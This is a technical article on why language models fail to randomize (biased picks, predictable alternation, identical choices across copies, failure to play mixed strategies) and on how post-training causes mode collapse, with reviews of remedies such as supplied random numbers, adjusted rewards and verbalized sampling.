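When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it answered 42 in 78 percent of calls. When they told it not to pick 42, it picked 37 in 52 percent of calls. Walking the model through a sampling algorithm did not help, because the algorithm starts with a random number and the model has the same strong habits when it picks that number.

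Seeing its earlier answers helps a model get the totals right but makes each choice predictable. Foster had the models make ten decisions each, with their previous choices visible. With a fifty-fifty target, five of the six models switched letters between consecutive decisions 80 to 99 percent of the time. All 48 of Gemma's sequences contained exactly five of each letter, while fair coin flips would produce that split in only about 12 of 48 sequences. With uneven targets, Gemma and Qwen filled quotas, while the other four models kept choosing the likelier letter.

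Within a single reply, a model's later answers also compensate for its earlier ones. When Yang and Zhang asked for two answers at once, each with a 49 percent chance of being a 1, the first was nearly always 0 and the second nearly always 1.

A model can also use details of its prompt as a source of randomness. The models that Ezaki and colleagues tested, for example, based their choices on ID numbers in the prompt. This can work if each number is random and private, but it fails when several agents see the same number.

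In the test with groups of four copies, the target was for a third of the copies to join a task. When each copy had its own random ID number, GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash did about as well as independent draws would have. When all four copies saw the same number, they made the same choice in 91 percent of the GPT-6 Sol groups and 88 percent of the Gemini groups. Four independent agents that each joined with probability 1/3 would all make the same choice about 21 percent of the time.

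The prompt in that test did not ask for a random choice. Adding an instruction to choose at random and independently of the others lowered the share of unanimous groups only to 61 percent for GPT-6 Sol and 69 percent for Gemini.

The audit test asked for a random selection. GPT-6 Sol picked mostly low ID numbers, and it did so again with a new batch of requests. The other three models selected at most 4 of the first 1,008 requests, although the target of 1 percent would have been about 10. Models that nearly always take the likelier option would be expected to do roughly this, because the likelier option for every request was not to select it.

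### Random strings and rejected guesses

Misaki and Akiba (2025), in *String Seed of Thought*, avoid a model's bias toward certain numbers by asking it to write a long random string and then do arithmetic on the string to reach a decision. Suppose an agent should check an insurance claim with probability 30 percent. It decides to turn the string into a number, divide by 10, and check the claim if the remainder is 0, 1 or 2. If it writes "qX7", which computers store as the numbers 113, 88 and 55, the sum is 256 and the remainder is 6, so the agent doesn't check the claim.

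In practice the string should be much longer, because length makes up for bias. Suppose each character's number is odd with probability 70 percent, independently of the others. The chance that the sum of n characters is even is

½(1 + (−0.4)ⁿ).

This probability is 30 percent for one character, 58 percent for two and 50.005 percent for ten. Token sampling adds a little randomness with each character, and the sum combines it. A single "random" number doesn't accumulate randomness this way, which explains why this method can work when a sampling algorithm that starts from one number does not.

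Misaki and Akiba measured error with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of the KL divergence. For a coin that should land heads 30 percent of the time, their prompt cut the error of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 by 98 percent, to about the level of an ordinary random number generator. It cut GPT-4o's error by 92 percent, to about five times the generator's. In rock-paper-scissors against ten programs built to exploit patterns, a model using the method broke even on average, but it did worse when the prompt only told it to play at random.

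The method has several weaknesses. Models with fewer than about 8 billion parameters may get the arithmetic wrong. A model can also base its choice on only the first character of the string, which may be the same every time. Copies that share a prompt and a seed would write the same string and make the same choice. Writing and processing a string for every decision is also slow if the model makes many decisions.

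In another method, from *Flipping Against All Odds* (Xiao, Zenn and colleagues, 2025), a program flips a fair coin to propose a 0 or a 1, and the model only accepts or rejects the proposal. If the model rejects it, the program flips again. This is a verbal form of rejection sampling, a standard technique in statistics. If 30 percent of the results should be 1s, the model should accept every 0 and accept a 1 with probability 3/7. Out of 14 proposals, it would typically accept all seven 0s and three of the seven 1s, so three of the ten results would be 1s.

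The model still has to randomize whenever the program proposes a 1, but its errors affect the results less. If it accepts 1s 53 percent of the time instead of 43 percent, 35 percent of the results are 1s instead of 30 percent.

Xiao and colleagues tried 101 target probabilities, from 0 to 100 percent. Llama 3.1 70B's average error fell from about 20 percentage points to 6, while a perfect randomizer would have averaged about 3 with the same number of draws. Much of the gain came from the program's coin, since the error was about 12 points when the program always proposed a 1 instead of flipping it. The model often miscalculated the probability of acceptance, but a prompt that corrected the calculation made the results slightly worse.

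The method can also do worse than asking the model directly when one result should be much more common than the other. According to the researchers' analysis, if 99 percent of the results should be 1s, the method is sure to do better only if the model's bias is below about 1 percentage point. It would also do little for a model that always picks the likelier option, because that model would accept the less common result either every time or never, and the share of 1s could only be 0, 50 or 100 percent. The method already needs a program that produces random numbers, so it is simpler to give the model one of those numbers directly.

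### Supplying the random number

Foster gave the models a tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1 and let them decide whether and how to use it. When the prompt stated the probabilities, all six models used the tool in at least 99 percent of decisions. Haiku 5.5's average error fell from 16.80 percentage points to 2.13, no more than a perfect randomizer would show by chance. The other five models' errors fell to between 0.9 and 3.0 points.

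The models evidently understood that the prompt called for a random choice, since they chose to use the tool, and they could turn a random number into the right action. They failed without the tool only because they lacked a random number.

Other experiments had similar results. In Ezaki and colleagues' audit test, each of four models received a random number with every request and followed it in at least 1,004 of 1,008 cases. Only six of those numbers required a review. Every model chose to review in all six cases, but so few cases provide little evidence about rare actions. Gu and colleagues found that even a model with 4 billion parameters could use a supplied number to choose fairly among ten digits, but producing numbers that followed a bell curve required a model with 8 billion.

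Letting a model write its own code to randomize is less reliable than giving it a random number. When Gu and colleagues let Gemini models run programs, every call started in a fresh environment, apparently with the same fixed seed, so the results kept repeating. Telling the models to use the current time as a seed helped, but Gemini 2.5 did not always do so, and calls made at almost the same moment could still be biased toward the same numbers. Gu and colleagues suggest using a shared random number generator that keeps its state between calls.

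A model that can describe a distribution can also leave the sampling entirely to a program. Jang and colleagues tried this with 100 questions from American opinion surveys. The average distance from the real results was 0.46 when GPT-4o answered as 100 simulated people, one at a time, and 0.22 when it stated the distribution in one reply. For researchers who need a separate answer from each simulated person, changing the wording of the question and the order of the options from call to call cut the error by 21 percent.

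### Working out the probabilities

Even with a perfect source of randomness, a model can choose the wrong probabilities. Foster tested this with a version of Ann and Bob's coin game in which one prize varies. In the lowest-stakes version, Ann earns $10 × k if both coins show heads, $20 if both show tails, and $10 if they differ. Bob earns $20 if the coins differ and $10 if they match. The multiplier k is 2, 4 or 8.

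If Bob shows heads with probability q, Ann can expect 10kq + 10(1 − q) dollars from showing heads and 10q + 20(1 − q) from showing tails. The two are equal when q = 1/k, so in equilibrium Bob shows heads less often as Ann's prize for heads grows. Bob's own prizes do not depend on k, so Ann should show heads half the time whatever k is.

The models based their choices on their own prizes instead. When k was 8 and they played Ann with reasoning but without the tool, they chose heads in 95 to 99.7 percent of replies. People in an earlier experiment chose heads 96 percent of the time. If Bob expects this, he shows tails, and Ann earns $10 instead of the $18.75 she would average in equilibrium. In Bob's role, four of the six models chose heads less often when k rose from 2 to 4. Their choices hardly changed when k rose to 8, although the right probability of heads falls from 25 to 12.5 percent.

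Models are more likely to find the right odds when they recognize the game. When Yang and Zhang named matching pennies in the prompt, the models could work out the correct mixed strategy but failed to carry it out. When the prompt instead described a similar game as a startup choosing between a luxury and an affordable product, the models mostly tried to guess what the competitor thought they were thinking, and their choices became erratic.

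In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) looked inside models for what keeps them from playing equilibrium strategies. Their main example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does, so the only equilibrium is for both to defect, which involves no randomizing. Yet three models with 32 to 72 billion parameters cooperated in every round when they answered without reasoning. The smaller Llama 3 8B nearly always defected.

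A language model processes its input in a series of layers, and researchers can estimate which word it would produce if it stopped at any layer. In Llama 3 8B, the first three-quarters of the layers favored "Defect". The probability of "Cooperate" then rose to 95 percent, and the final layer cut it to 39 percent. In the 70-billion-parameter version, a similar late rise ended at 82 percent. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos could move the smaller model's probability of cooperating anywhere from 0 to 92.5 percent by adjusting one component of its internal signals.

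The late rise depended on what the actions were called. When the researchers renamed them "Circle" and "Square", the rise disappeared, and the larger models no longer cooperated every time.

This mechanism explains a habit of cooperating, but not the failure to randomize. Adjusting the same component did not reliably control how the models played matching pennies. The prompt gave the equilibrium frequencies for that game, and the larger models came close to them, but by alternating, so an opponent could have predicted their moves. The researchers also generated 12 games at random whose only equilibrium is mixed and gave the actions neutral names. No model came near the equilibrium in any of them. Since the models had no randomizer, we can't tell from these games whether they miscalculated the probabilities or failed to sample from them.

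### Deciding to randomize

Foster read a sample of the models' reasoning in the coin game. In all 48 replies sampled from Gemma, from Qwen and from Haiku in Bob's role, the model worked out the equilibrium probabilities and then argued for a single action. In some replies, the model chose the action with the higher equilibrium probability. In one reply, Gemma wrote that in equilibrium it would be flipping a coin, continued "But since I have to pick one", and chose heads.

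This reasoning has some merit, because a player loses nothing by picking one action against an opponent who plays the equilibrium strategy. The prompt also described a game played only once and did not ask for a random choice. But copies of a model tend to reason their way to the same action. When k was 4 or 8, Gemma chose heads in all 40 replies for 65 of the 72 versions of Ann's prompt, so an opponent who had seen a few of those replies could have predicted the rest.

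The random number tool helped only the models that used it. When k was 2 and the payoffs favored neither side of the coin, Gemma used the tool in 98 percent of decisions, Qwen in 96 percent and Gemini in all of them. All three used it much less when Ann's prize for heads was larger.

| Model | Decisions with a random draw when k was 4 or 8 | Average error in the game with the tool available |
|---|---|---|
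| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Nearly all | 2.2 points |
| GPT-6 Luna | 85% | 4.8 points |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 94% | 5.4 points |
| Qwen3.8 | 62% | 8.5 points |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 38% (k = 8 only) | 12.0 points |
| Gemma 4 | 7% | 19.1 points |

Even a model that played perfectly would have shown some error by chance: 1.9 points for Haiku, Luna and Gemini, and 1.0 for the others, because Foster collected more replies from them. An opponent who had studied half of the replies could have earned about 4 to 14 percent more than the equilibrium payoff against Gemma, Qwen, Gemini and Nemotron. The estimated gain against Haiku and Luna was too small to distinguish from zero.

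The remaining errors have different causes. Gemma used the tool in all 4,320 decisions when the prompt stated the probabilities, so its problem in the game was not recognizing that it should draw, and an explicit instruction to randomize might fix this. Nemotron usually did draw, but its choices in Bob's role were still far from the equilibrium, which suggests that it was using the wrong probabilities and would need to be given the right ones.

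A standing instruction to randomize would create the risk that a model randomizes when it shouldn't. Misaki and Akiba warn that their prompt could distract a model from questions that have only one right answer. These experiments tested models on games, lotteries and open-ended requests, so they provide little evidence about whether a model with a randomizer would avoid using it when one action is clearly best.

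## Why training pushes models towards one answer

A base model, which has learned only to predict text, produces each continuation roughly as often as it occurred in the training data. After developers train it further to follow instructions, please human raters or solve problems, it often concentrates on a few answers even when others are equally good. Researchers call this mode collapse, and much of it results from what the training rewards.

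### Reward alone never calls for variety

Suppose someone asks a model for a joke about coffee, and it knows three. In reinforcement learning, the model produces an answer y, receives a reward r(y), and becomes more likely to repeat answers that earned high rewards. The aim is to find the policy π with the highest expected reward, summed over all possible answers:

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y).

The expected reward of a mixture of answers is a weighted average of their individual rewards, so it can't exceed the reward of the best single answer. If joke A gets a reward of 0.90 and joke B gets 0.89, the only optimal policy is to tell A every time.

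If a reward scores each answer separately, ten copies of one joke earn as much as ten different jokes of the same quality. This kind of reward can't express a target like telling joke A 30 percent of the time and joke B the rest. That mixture would be optimal only if A and B earned the same reward, and then always telling A would be just as good.

### How training breaks a tie

When two answers tie, training tends to drift towards one of them because it uses a limited number of samples, though in theory it could leave both in use.

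Suppose jokes A and B both earn a reward of 1, and the model tells each half the time. Policy gradient, the basic training method, raises the score of whichever joke the model told and lowers the score of the other. If the model happens to tell A, a large update might raise A's probability to 73 percent. The model is now more likely to tell A again, and if it does, a second update would raise A to 82 percent. If it tells B next instead, A would fall from 73 to 39 percent. Real updates are much smaller, but they follow the same pattern.

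On average, these updates do not change the gap between the two scores, so the training favors neither joke. But the gap changes randomly, and once it is wide, the model rarely tells the less likely joke, so the gap can stay wide for a long time. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this for a simplified model. Even after the model has stopped making mistakes, each update on average leaves it at least as far from an even spread over the correct answers as before, measured by KL divergence.

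In another experiment, a small language model learned to find routes through a network of 100 points. During training, it came to give a correct route every time, but the number of different correct routes among 100 attempts kept falling until it gave only one route for each pair of points.

Many developers use a method called GRPO, which draws a group of answers to each prompt and compares each reward with the group's average. If every answer in the group is correct, nothing changes. But wrong answers bring the drift back, as an equation from Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, shows. Let a be the amount by which an answer's reward exceeds the model's average reward. With idealized training that has no sampling noise, the log of the ratio between two answers' probabilities changes at the rate

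p₁a₁ − p₂a₂.

If both answers are correct, a is the same for both, so the more probable one gains faster. Suppose a model gives correct answer A 50 percent of the time, correct answer B 30 percent of the time, and a wrong answer the rest of the time. When training has reduced the wrong answer to 1 percent, A is at about 78 percent and B at about 21 percent. If A and B had kept their original ratio, they would be at about 62 and 37 percent.

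Training on expected reward doesn't always cause collapse, although Sinha and colleagues call it inevitable whatever penalties developers add. If all the answers earn the same reward, a is zero for each of them and the equation predicts no change. A penalty for leaving the base model also counteracts collapse by pushing the model back towards it.

Training can reward an answer only if the model produces it, so rare correct answers are also less likely to be rewarded. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (Gai, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) calls this selection bias. In 16 attempts, a model has a 97 percent chance of producing a correct answer that it gives 20 percent of the time, but only a 15 percent chance if it gives that answer 1 percent of the time.

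### The optimum under a KL penalty

Developers usually add the KL penalty described earlier, which keeps the trained policy π close to the base model π₀:

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β KL(π‖π₀).

Here β is the strength of the penalty, so a larger β means a weaker pursuit of reward, the reverse of its role in earlier formulas. To find the best policy, define

π\*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for r(y) and substituting the result into the objective gives

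J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π‖π\*).

The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence in the second is zero when π equals π\* and positive otherwise, so π\* is the only optimum. It is the base probability multiplied by exp(reward/β) and rescaled. For any two answers, the constant Z cancels:

π\*(y₁) / π\*(y₂) = π₀(y₁) / π₀(y₂) × exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂)) / β).

The table shows how much training multiplies the odds in favor of the better answer.

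| Reward gap | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 2.7 | 22,000 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 22,000 | 3 × 10⁴³ |

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026), GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues use this formula to argue that collapse is often the correct solution to the problem developers set, so even unlimited computing power and perfect training would not prevent it. The preprint, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2025), identifies two common ways this happens.

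One cause is a weak penalty combined with small differences in reward. At β = 0.001, which the preprint describes as a commonly used value, a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds in favor of the higher-scoring answer by more than 10⁴³. A reward model will almost never score two good jokes closely enough for the trained model to keep using both.

Training can also leave a model favoring one answer when all correct answers earn the same reward but the base model strongly prefers one of them. In mathematics and programming, training typically gives a reward of 1 for any correct answer and 0 for any wrong one. The exponential factor is then the same for all correct answers, so their relative probabilities stay the same as in the base model. If the base model favors one correct method over another 99 to 1, the optimum does too, and changing β doesn't alter that ratio.

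When the rarer answer is also the better one, exactly one value of β makes the two answers equally likely. In one of the preprint's examples, the base model produces an answer worth 0.75 about 6.7 times as often as an answer worth 1, and that value is β ≈ 0.13. A higher β strengthens the penalty and makes the common answer the more likely one, while a lower β does the same for the better answer by weakening the penalty.

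GX-Chen and colleagues also trained a model with 3 billion parameters to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. Over a range of penalties and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up giving a single answer. Most settled on 1, which the base model favored. The formula explains why training didn't make 2 more likely relative to 1, but not why one of the answers would disappear completely or why a run would settle on 2. Drift from limited sampling is a likely reason.

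### When the penalty preserves variety

The same penalty keeps the probability of every answer the base model could give above zero. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same optimum and concludes from this that the policy "cannot collapse to a deterministic or low-support distribution." That is correct only in a narrow sense, because no user will ever see an answer with a probability of 10⁻⁴³.

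Wang and colleagues give better evidence from a route-finding task. Models with the penalty kept producing many different routes but made more mistakes, and a stronger penalty increased both the variety and the mistakes. The penalty keeps a model close to its base model, which preserves useful alternatives when the base model is already good but also preserves its errors when it is poor.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* treats the penalty as more than a safeguard. The base model acts as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence, and the optimum is the updated distribution. On this view, the goal is a spread of answers, and maximizing reward without a penalty is the wrong objective for a language model.

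The two sides agree on the formula but emphasize different cases. The penalty preserves the base model's variety only when β is large compared with the differences in reward, and it cannot create variety that the base model lacks.

Actual training may also miss the optimum. Developers cannot calculate the KL divergence over all possible texts, so they estimate it from samples. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) examines four ways of putting two common estimates into the training code. Only one pushes the model in the right direction on average. Another has no effect on average, so training with it should resemble training without a penalty. It made some runs unstable. Training was stable with the version that GRPO made popular, but that version is also biased. The value of β is therefore not enough to predict how much variety a model will keep.

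### Raters who prefer the familiar

The reward itself can favor typical answers. Psychologists have found that people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, tested whether this affects the ratings that developers use for training. They took 6,874 pairs of answers in which raters had judged both answers to a prompt equally correct, and compared the raters' scores for overall helpfulness. They modeled the score as

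r(y) = true quality + α ln π₀(y),

where π₀(y) is the probability that a base model gives the text. If raters had no preference for typical text, α would be zero. The estimates were 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each with a margin of 0.07.

Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum gives

π\*(y) ∝ π₀(y)^γ × exp(true quality / β), with γ = 1 + α/β.

Among equally good answers, training now raises the base model's probability ratios to a power, γ, greater than 1. If α is 0.5 and β is 0.1, γ is 6, and an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 2⁶, or 64, times as likely. These values are illustrative, because the measured α depends on the rating scale and on the average probability per token, but the direction of the effect does not depend on the scale. A perfect reward model would reproduce the raters' bias, and according to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse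 and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), collecting more preference data does not remove it either.

Ratings can also hide disagreement. Jiang and colleagues collected 31,250 human judgments of answers to open-ended requests, with 25 people judging each example. Reward models and language models acting as judges matched the human ratings less well where people's tastes differed, even when the answers were of similar overall quality. A reward model that gives each answer one score cannot record that half the raters loved a joke and the other half did not.

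Imitation can have a similar effect. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train a model to make example answers more likely. The best solution is to give each answer to a prompt as often as it appears in the data. If only one answer appears, that means giving it every time, even though the person who wrote it might have accepted many others.

### Measuring what training removes

*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compared base models with versions trained to be helpful and safe. The tasks were generating random numbers, playing rock-paper-scissors and hide-and-seek, and creative writing, and the base models consistently did better. The trained models favored the number 7, became almost fully predictable in some game situations, and wrote pleasant but less original text. Models with higher scores on common benchmarks tended to do worse on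 these tasks.

To find which stage of training makes a model's answers less varied, Zhang and colleagues tested released versions of Tulu 3, a 70-billion-parameter model, from several stages of its training. They asked each version to continue poems and scored how much its continuations differed in meaning, from 0 to 100 percent. The base model scored 45.4 percent. The score fell to 20.8 percent after supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, and to 10.8 percent after training on people's preferences between answers. Supervised fine-tuning caused the larger drop in this model, although most explanations of mode collapse focus on rewards and preferences.

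The chat template, which marks who is speaking in each request, also contributes. Yun, An and colleagues found in *The Price of Format* that these markers make answers to open-ended requests more alike, even at high temperatures. Jang and colleagues found that GPT-4o can describe distributions it cannot sample from, and they link this failure to training for instruction following. When the prompt called for equal probabilities, GPT-4o returned the same option in more than 94 percent of calls.

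Different models also give similar answers. In Jiang and colleagues' "Artificial Hivemind" study, answers from different models to the same request had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the same developer wrote the same motto for a self-help page, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." Even at a temperature of 2 and with a sampling method designed to increase variety, 61 percent of pairs of answers from the same model had a similarity above 0.8.

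The study's best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues reported that answers from 25 models formed two main clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the request with 15 newer models and found that 80.5 percent of the 750 answers described time as a river. Weavers appeared in 13.6 percent, less often than sculptors or pickpockets, and there were many rarer images. Of the twelve subjects they tried, time produced some of the least varied answers. These results support the claim that models favor one answer, but not that there are only two clusters. A model that still sometimes produces the rarer images may need only a different prompt to use them more.

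### Losing the ability to take the other side

A model with a narrow default could still be useful if it followed instructions to answer differently. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested whether training damages this ability too. They used questions about everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, each reflecting one side of a cultural value, such as individualism or collectivism. For each of six values, they trained one copy of a model towards each side and tested both copies on new questions, including some about work and family, topics the training had left out.

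With supervised fine-tuning, the models chose the trained side on nearly all the new questions after training on a small fraction of the data. As training continued, they also became worse at choosing the other side when the prompt explicitly told them to. Training on rewards and on preferences had the same two effects, and a weaker penalty for diverging from the base model made the models even worse at choosing the other side. Most of these failures occurred because the models could no longer identify which answer matched the requested view, and only a small share were outright refusals.

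Dierking and colleagues restored much of the lost ability by training the models only to recognize which answer expressed which view, and the default stayed mostly the same. The ability also declined when the models answered in their own words, but later than on multiple-choice questions. The experiments used deliberately one-sided training, so they do not measure how much ability commercial models have lost.

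For an agent that has to randomize, losing the ability to carry out some actions is more serious than sampling poorly among them. A random number generator can replace the model's sampling, but only if the model can still carry out whichever action the number selects.

### Rewards that depend on probability

A reward that scores each answer separately cannot encourage variety, so most remedies make the reward depend on how likely an answer is or on the model's other answers.

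Sinha and colleagues' inverse probability scaling divides each reward by the answer's probability. Suppose a model answers a prompt eight times, giving answer A six times and B twice, and every answer earns a reward of 1. After scaling, each A earns 1/0.75 = 1.33 and each B earns 1/0.25 = 4, so both answers receive a total of 8 and the more common one has no advantage. Training settles when each answer's probability is proportional to its reward before scaling. In a simulated grid with four equally good regions, the standard method settled on one region, while inverse probability scaling found all four and its distance from the target distribution was about a tenth of the standard method's.

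The method is a poor choice when one answer is better. If the doctor's two drugs had rewards of 0.8 and 0.6, she would prescribe the better one only 57 percent of the time, so 71 percent of her patients would get relief instead of 80 percent. The method also requires counting how often each answer occurs, which is difficult for free text because almost every reply is unique.

GX-Chen and colleagues keep the KL penalty and adjust the rewards to cancel the base model's preferences. They set a quality threshold and choose as an anchor z the answer above it that the base model is most likely to give. Every other answer above the threshold then earns

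r(z) + β(ln π₀(z) − ln π₀(y)).

The base model's probabilities cancel in the formula for the optimum, so all the good answers become equally likely. For example, if the base model gives two correct answers 80 and 20 percent of the time and β is 0.1, the rarer one gets a bonus of 0.1 × ln 4, or about 0.14.

With this change, the model learned to give both numbers about equally often in many runs of the 1-or-2 experiment. On creative requests, the number of distinct answers averaged 4.1 or 4.6, depending on the type of penalty, compared with 4.0 for GRPO. The margins of error were about 0.25, so only the larger gain suggests a real difference. A measure based on meaning did not improve.

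Gai and colleagues' differential smoothing is similar but allows a partial correction. It subtracts γ ln π₀(y) from the reward of correct answers only, where γ is now adjustable. If γ is half of β, a 4-to-1 preference between correct answers becomes 2 to 1.

Restricting the bonus to correct answers matters because a bonus for every unlikely answer also encourages unlikely mistakes. In Gai and colleagues' tests, the unrestricted bonus improved results on number puzzles with many solutions but worsened them on mathematics problems with few. Differential smoothing improved the chance of solving a problem both on the first attempt and within several attempts, with gains of up to 6.7 percent on a mathematics competition.

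### Matching a distribution or assigning roles

Training can also aim directly at a distribution. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, draw a group of answers to a prompt and calculate a target share for each, proportional to exp(r/α), where α is now a setting that controls the spread. They compare these shares with the model's relative preferences within the group and penalize the squared differences. A good answer that the model rarely gives therefore gains probability even if its reward is no higher than the others'.

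On planning puzzles with huge numbers of possible solutions, this method raised a score for solution quality from GRPO's 40.1 percent to 43.9 percent. Mathematical reasoning improved by 2 percent. Exploring more solutions can therefore lead to better ones, but these gains do not show that the model gives its answers at the right frequencies. The method also cannot help an answer that never appears in a group of sampled answers.

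Li and colleagues attribute mode collapse to the direction of the KL divergence. Standard training minimizes the reverse version, which textbooks describe as favoring a single peak of the target distribution, while the forward version covers all the peaks. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that this is true only of models too simple to fit the target. A flexible model can match a target with several peaks under either version, so the shape of the target matters more than the direction of the divergence.

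Dierking and colleagues let developers choose how often a model should take each side of a disputed question, such as half the time. Another language model classifies each answer by side, and training maximizes reward while keeping the shares close to the target. In theory, this changes how often the model takes each side, but within each side it chooses answers as it would after ordinary training. In their experiments, reward rose on one value while the split on another moved closer to its target. The result depends on how reliably the second model classifies the answers.

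*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) takes another approach, mode-conditioned training. Each prompt assigns the model one of up to six roles, with wording such as "You are role 1". During training, an answer earns a bonus for being far in meaning from the most similar answer given in another role. The bonus applies only if the answer's quality passes a threshold based on the original model's answers to the same prompt, so the model cannot earn it with nonsense. Penalties discourage the model from seeming different by writing at great length or switching languages.

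After training, the model named 40 different shades of blue in 100 replies, compared with 18 for the original. Its average score on seven tests of general ability rose by about 10 points. Users who want one ordinary answer can leave out the role. But something outside the model has to assign the role numbers, because if every copy of an agent runs as role 1, the copies will still resemble one another.

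### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Users can recover some variety without any further training. In the method that Zhang and colleagues call verbalized sampling, the user asks the model for several responses, such as five jokes about coffee, and the probability of each. The most typical reply to a request for one joke is the most typical joke, but when the request is for a distribution, it is a list of different jokes. The model can therefore offer variety even if its list is highly predictable.

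With this prompt, the models from the last two stages of Tulu 3's training still had a diversity score of about 30 percent on poems, two-thirds of the base model's score. In a separate test, people rated how different the two texts in each pair were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| What the prompt asks for | Jokes | Poems | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 1.83 | 1.90 | 2.74 |
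| Five answers | 2.93 | 2.07 | 2.76 |
| Five answers with probabilities | 3.01 | 2.39 | 3.06 |

For jokes, nearly all of the gain came from asking for a list. For poems and stories, the probabilities made more of a difference.

The variety can make model-written training data more useful. Zhang and colleagues had two models write 1,000 mathematics problems each and trained smaller models on them. The smaller models' average test accuracy was 32.8 percent before this training. It fell to 30.6 percent with problems requested one at a time and rose to 36.1 percent with problems requested along with their probabilities.

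The method uses more text per request, and quality falls if the list is too long. Large models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much variety as small ones and lost less quality. If a model always picks the first joke on the list, its answers are no more varied than before, but software can pick one at random instead.

Jiang and colleagues think methods applied while a model is in use are part of the solution, but that training should preserve variety by default, because otherwise users have to do much of the work of choosing and setting up a method. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably increased variety, and they object that the original study tested no training remedy. A developer can spare users this work by building the request for several answers into the software around the model.

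### Varied answers at the wrong frequencies

None of these remedies can work out what the frequencies ought to be. Each aims at a different distribution.

| Method | Distribution it aims at |
|---|---|
| KL penalty | The base model's, shifted towards high rewards |
| Inverse probability scaling | Proportional to reward |
| GX-Chen and colleagues' adjusted rewards | Equal among all answers above a threshold |
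| Differential smoothing | The base model's, evened out among correct answers |
| Li and colleagues' matching | Proportional to exp(reward/α) within each group |
| Dierking and colleagues' matching | Shares that the developer chooses |
| Mode-conditioned training | Good answers as far apart as possible |
| Asking for probabilities | Roughly the frequencies in the base model's training text |

Suppose an agent should check 10 percent of insurance claims at random, but its training counts both checking and skipping as acceptable. A method that makes acceptable answers equally likely would have it check half the claims. Asking the model for probabilities would not help much either. When Zhang and colleagues asked a model to name US states with probabilities, the result closely matched how often each state appears in a large collection of web text. Those probabilities are suitable for imitating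 web text, but not for choosing a state at random for an inspection.

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that outputs can also be more varied than the target, depending on the model and the data. Adding variety would make such a model worse. Further training on suitable examples moved models towards the target, whether their outputs had been too varied or not varied enough.

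If developers know how often an agent should check claims, they can train it to check at that rate. Suppose the target is 10 percent. Supervised fine-tuning has its optimum there if 10 percent of otherwise identical claims in the training examples receive a check. Inverse probability scaling has the same optimum if the reward is 0.1 for checking and 0.9 for skipping. With a KL penalty of β = 0.1 and a base model that checks half of all claims, the reward for skipping should be 0.1 × ln 9, or about 0.22, higher than the reward for checking. In the last two cases, the rewards only encode how often the agent should take each action and no longer measure how good the action is.

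A frequency learned in training is also hard to change. If the insurer doubles what cheaters lose when caught, the right checking rate falls from 10 percent to about 5 percent, and the developers would have to retrain the model or hope it adjusts. With an outside randomizer, the insurer only has to change the threshold from 0.10 to 0.05.
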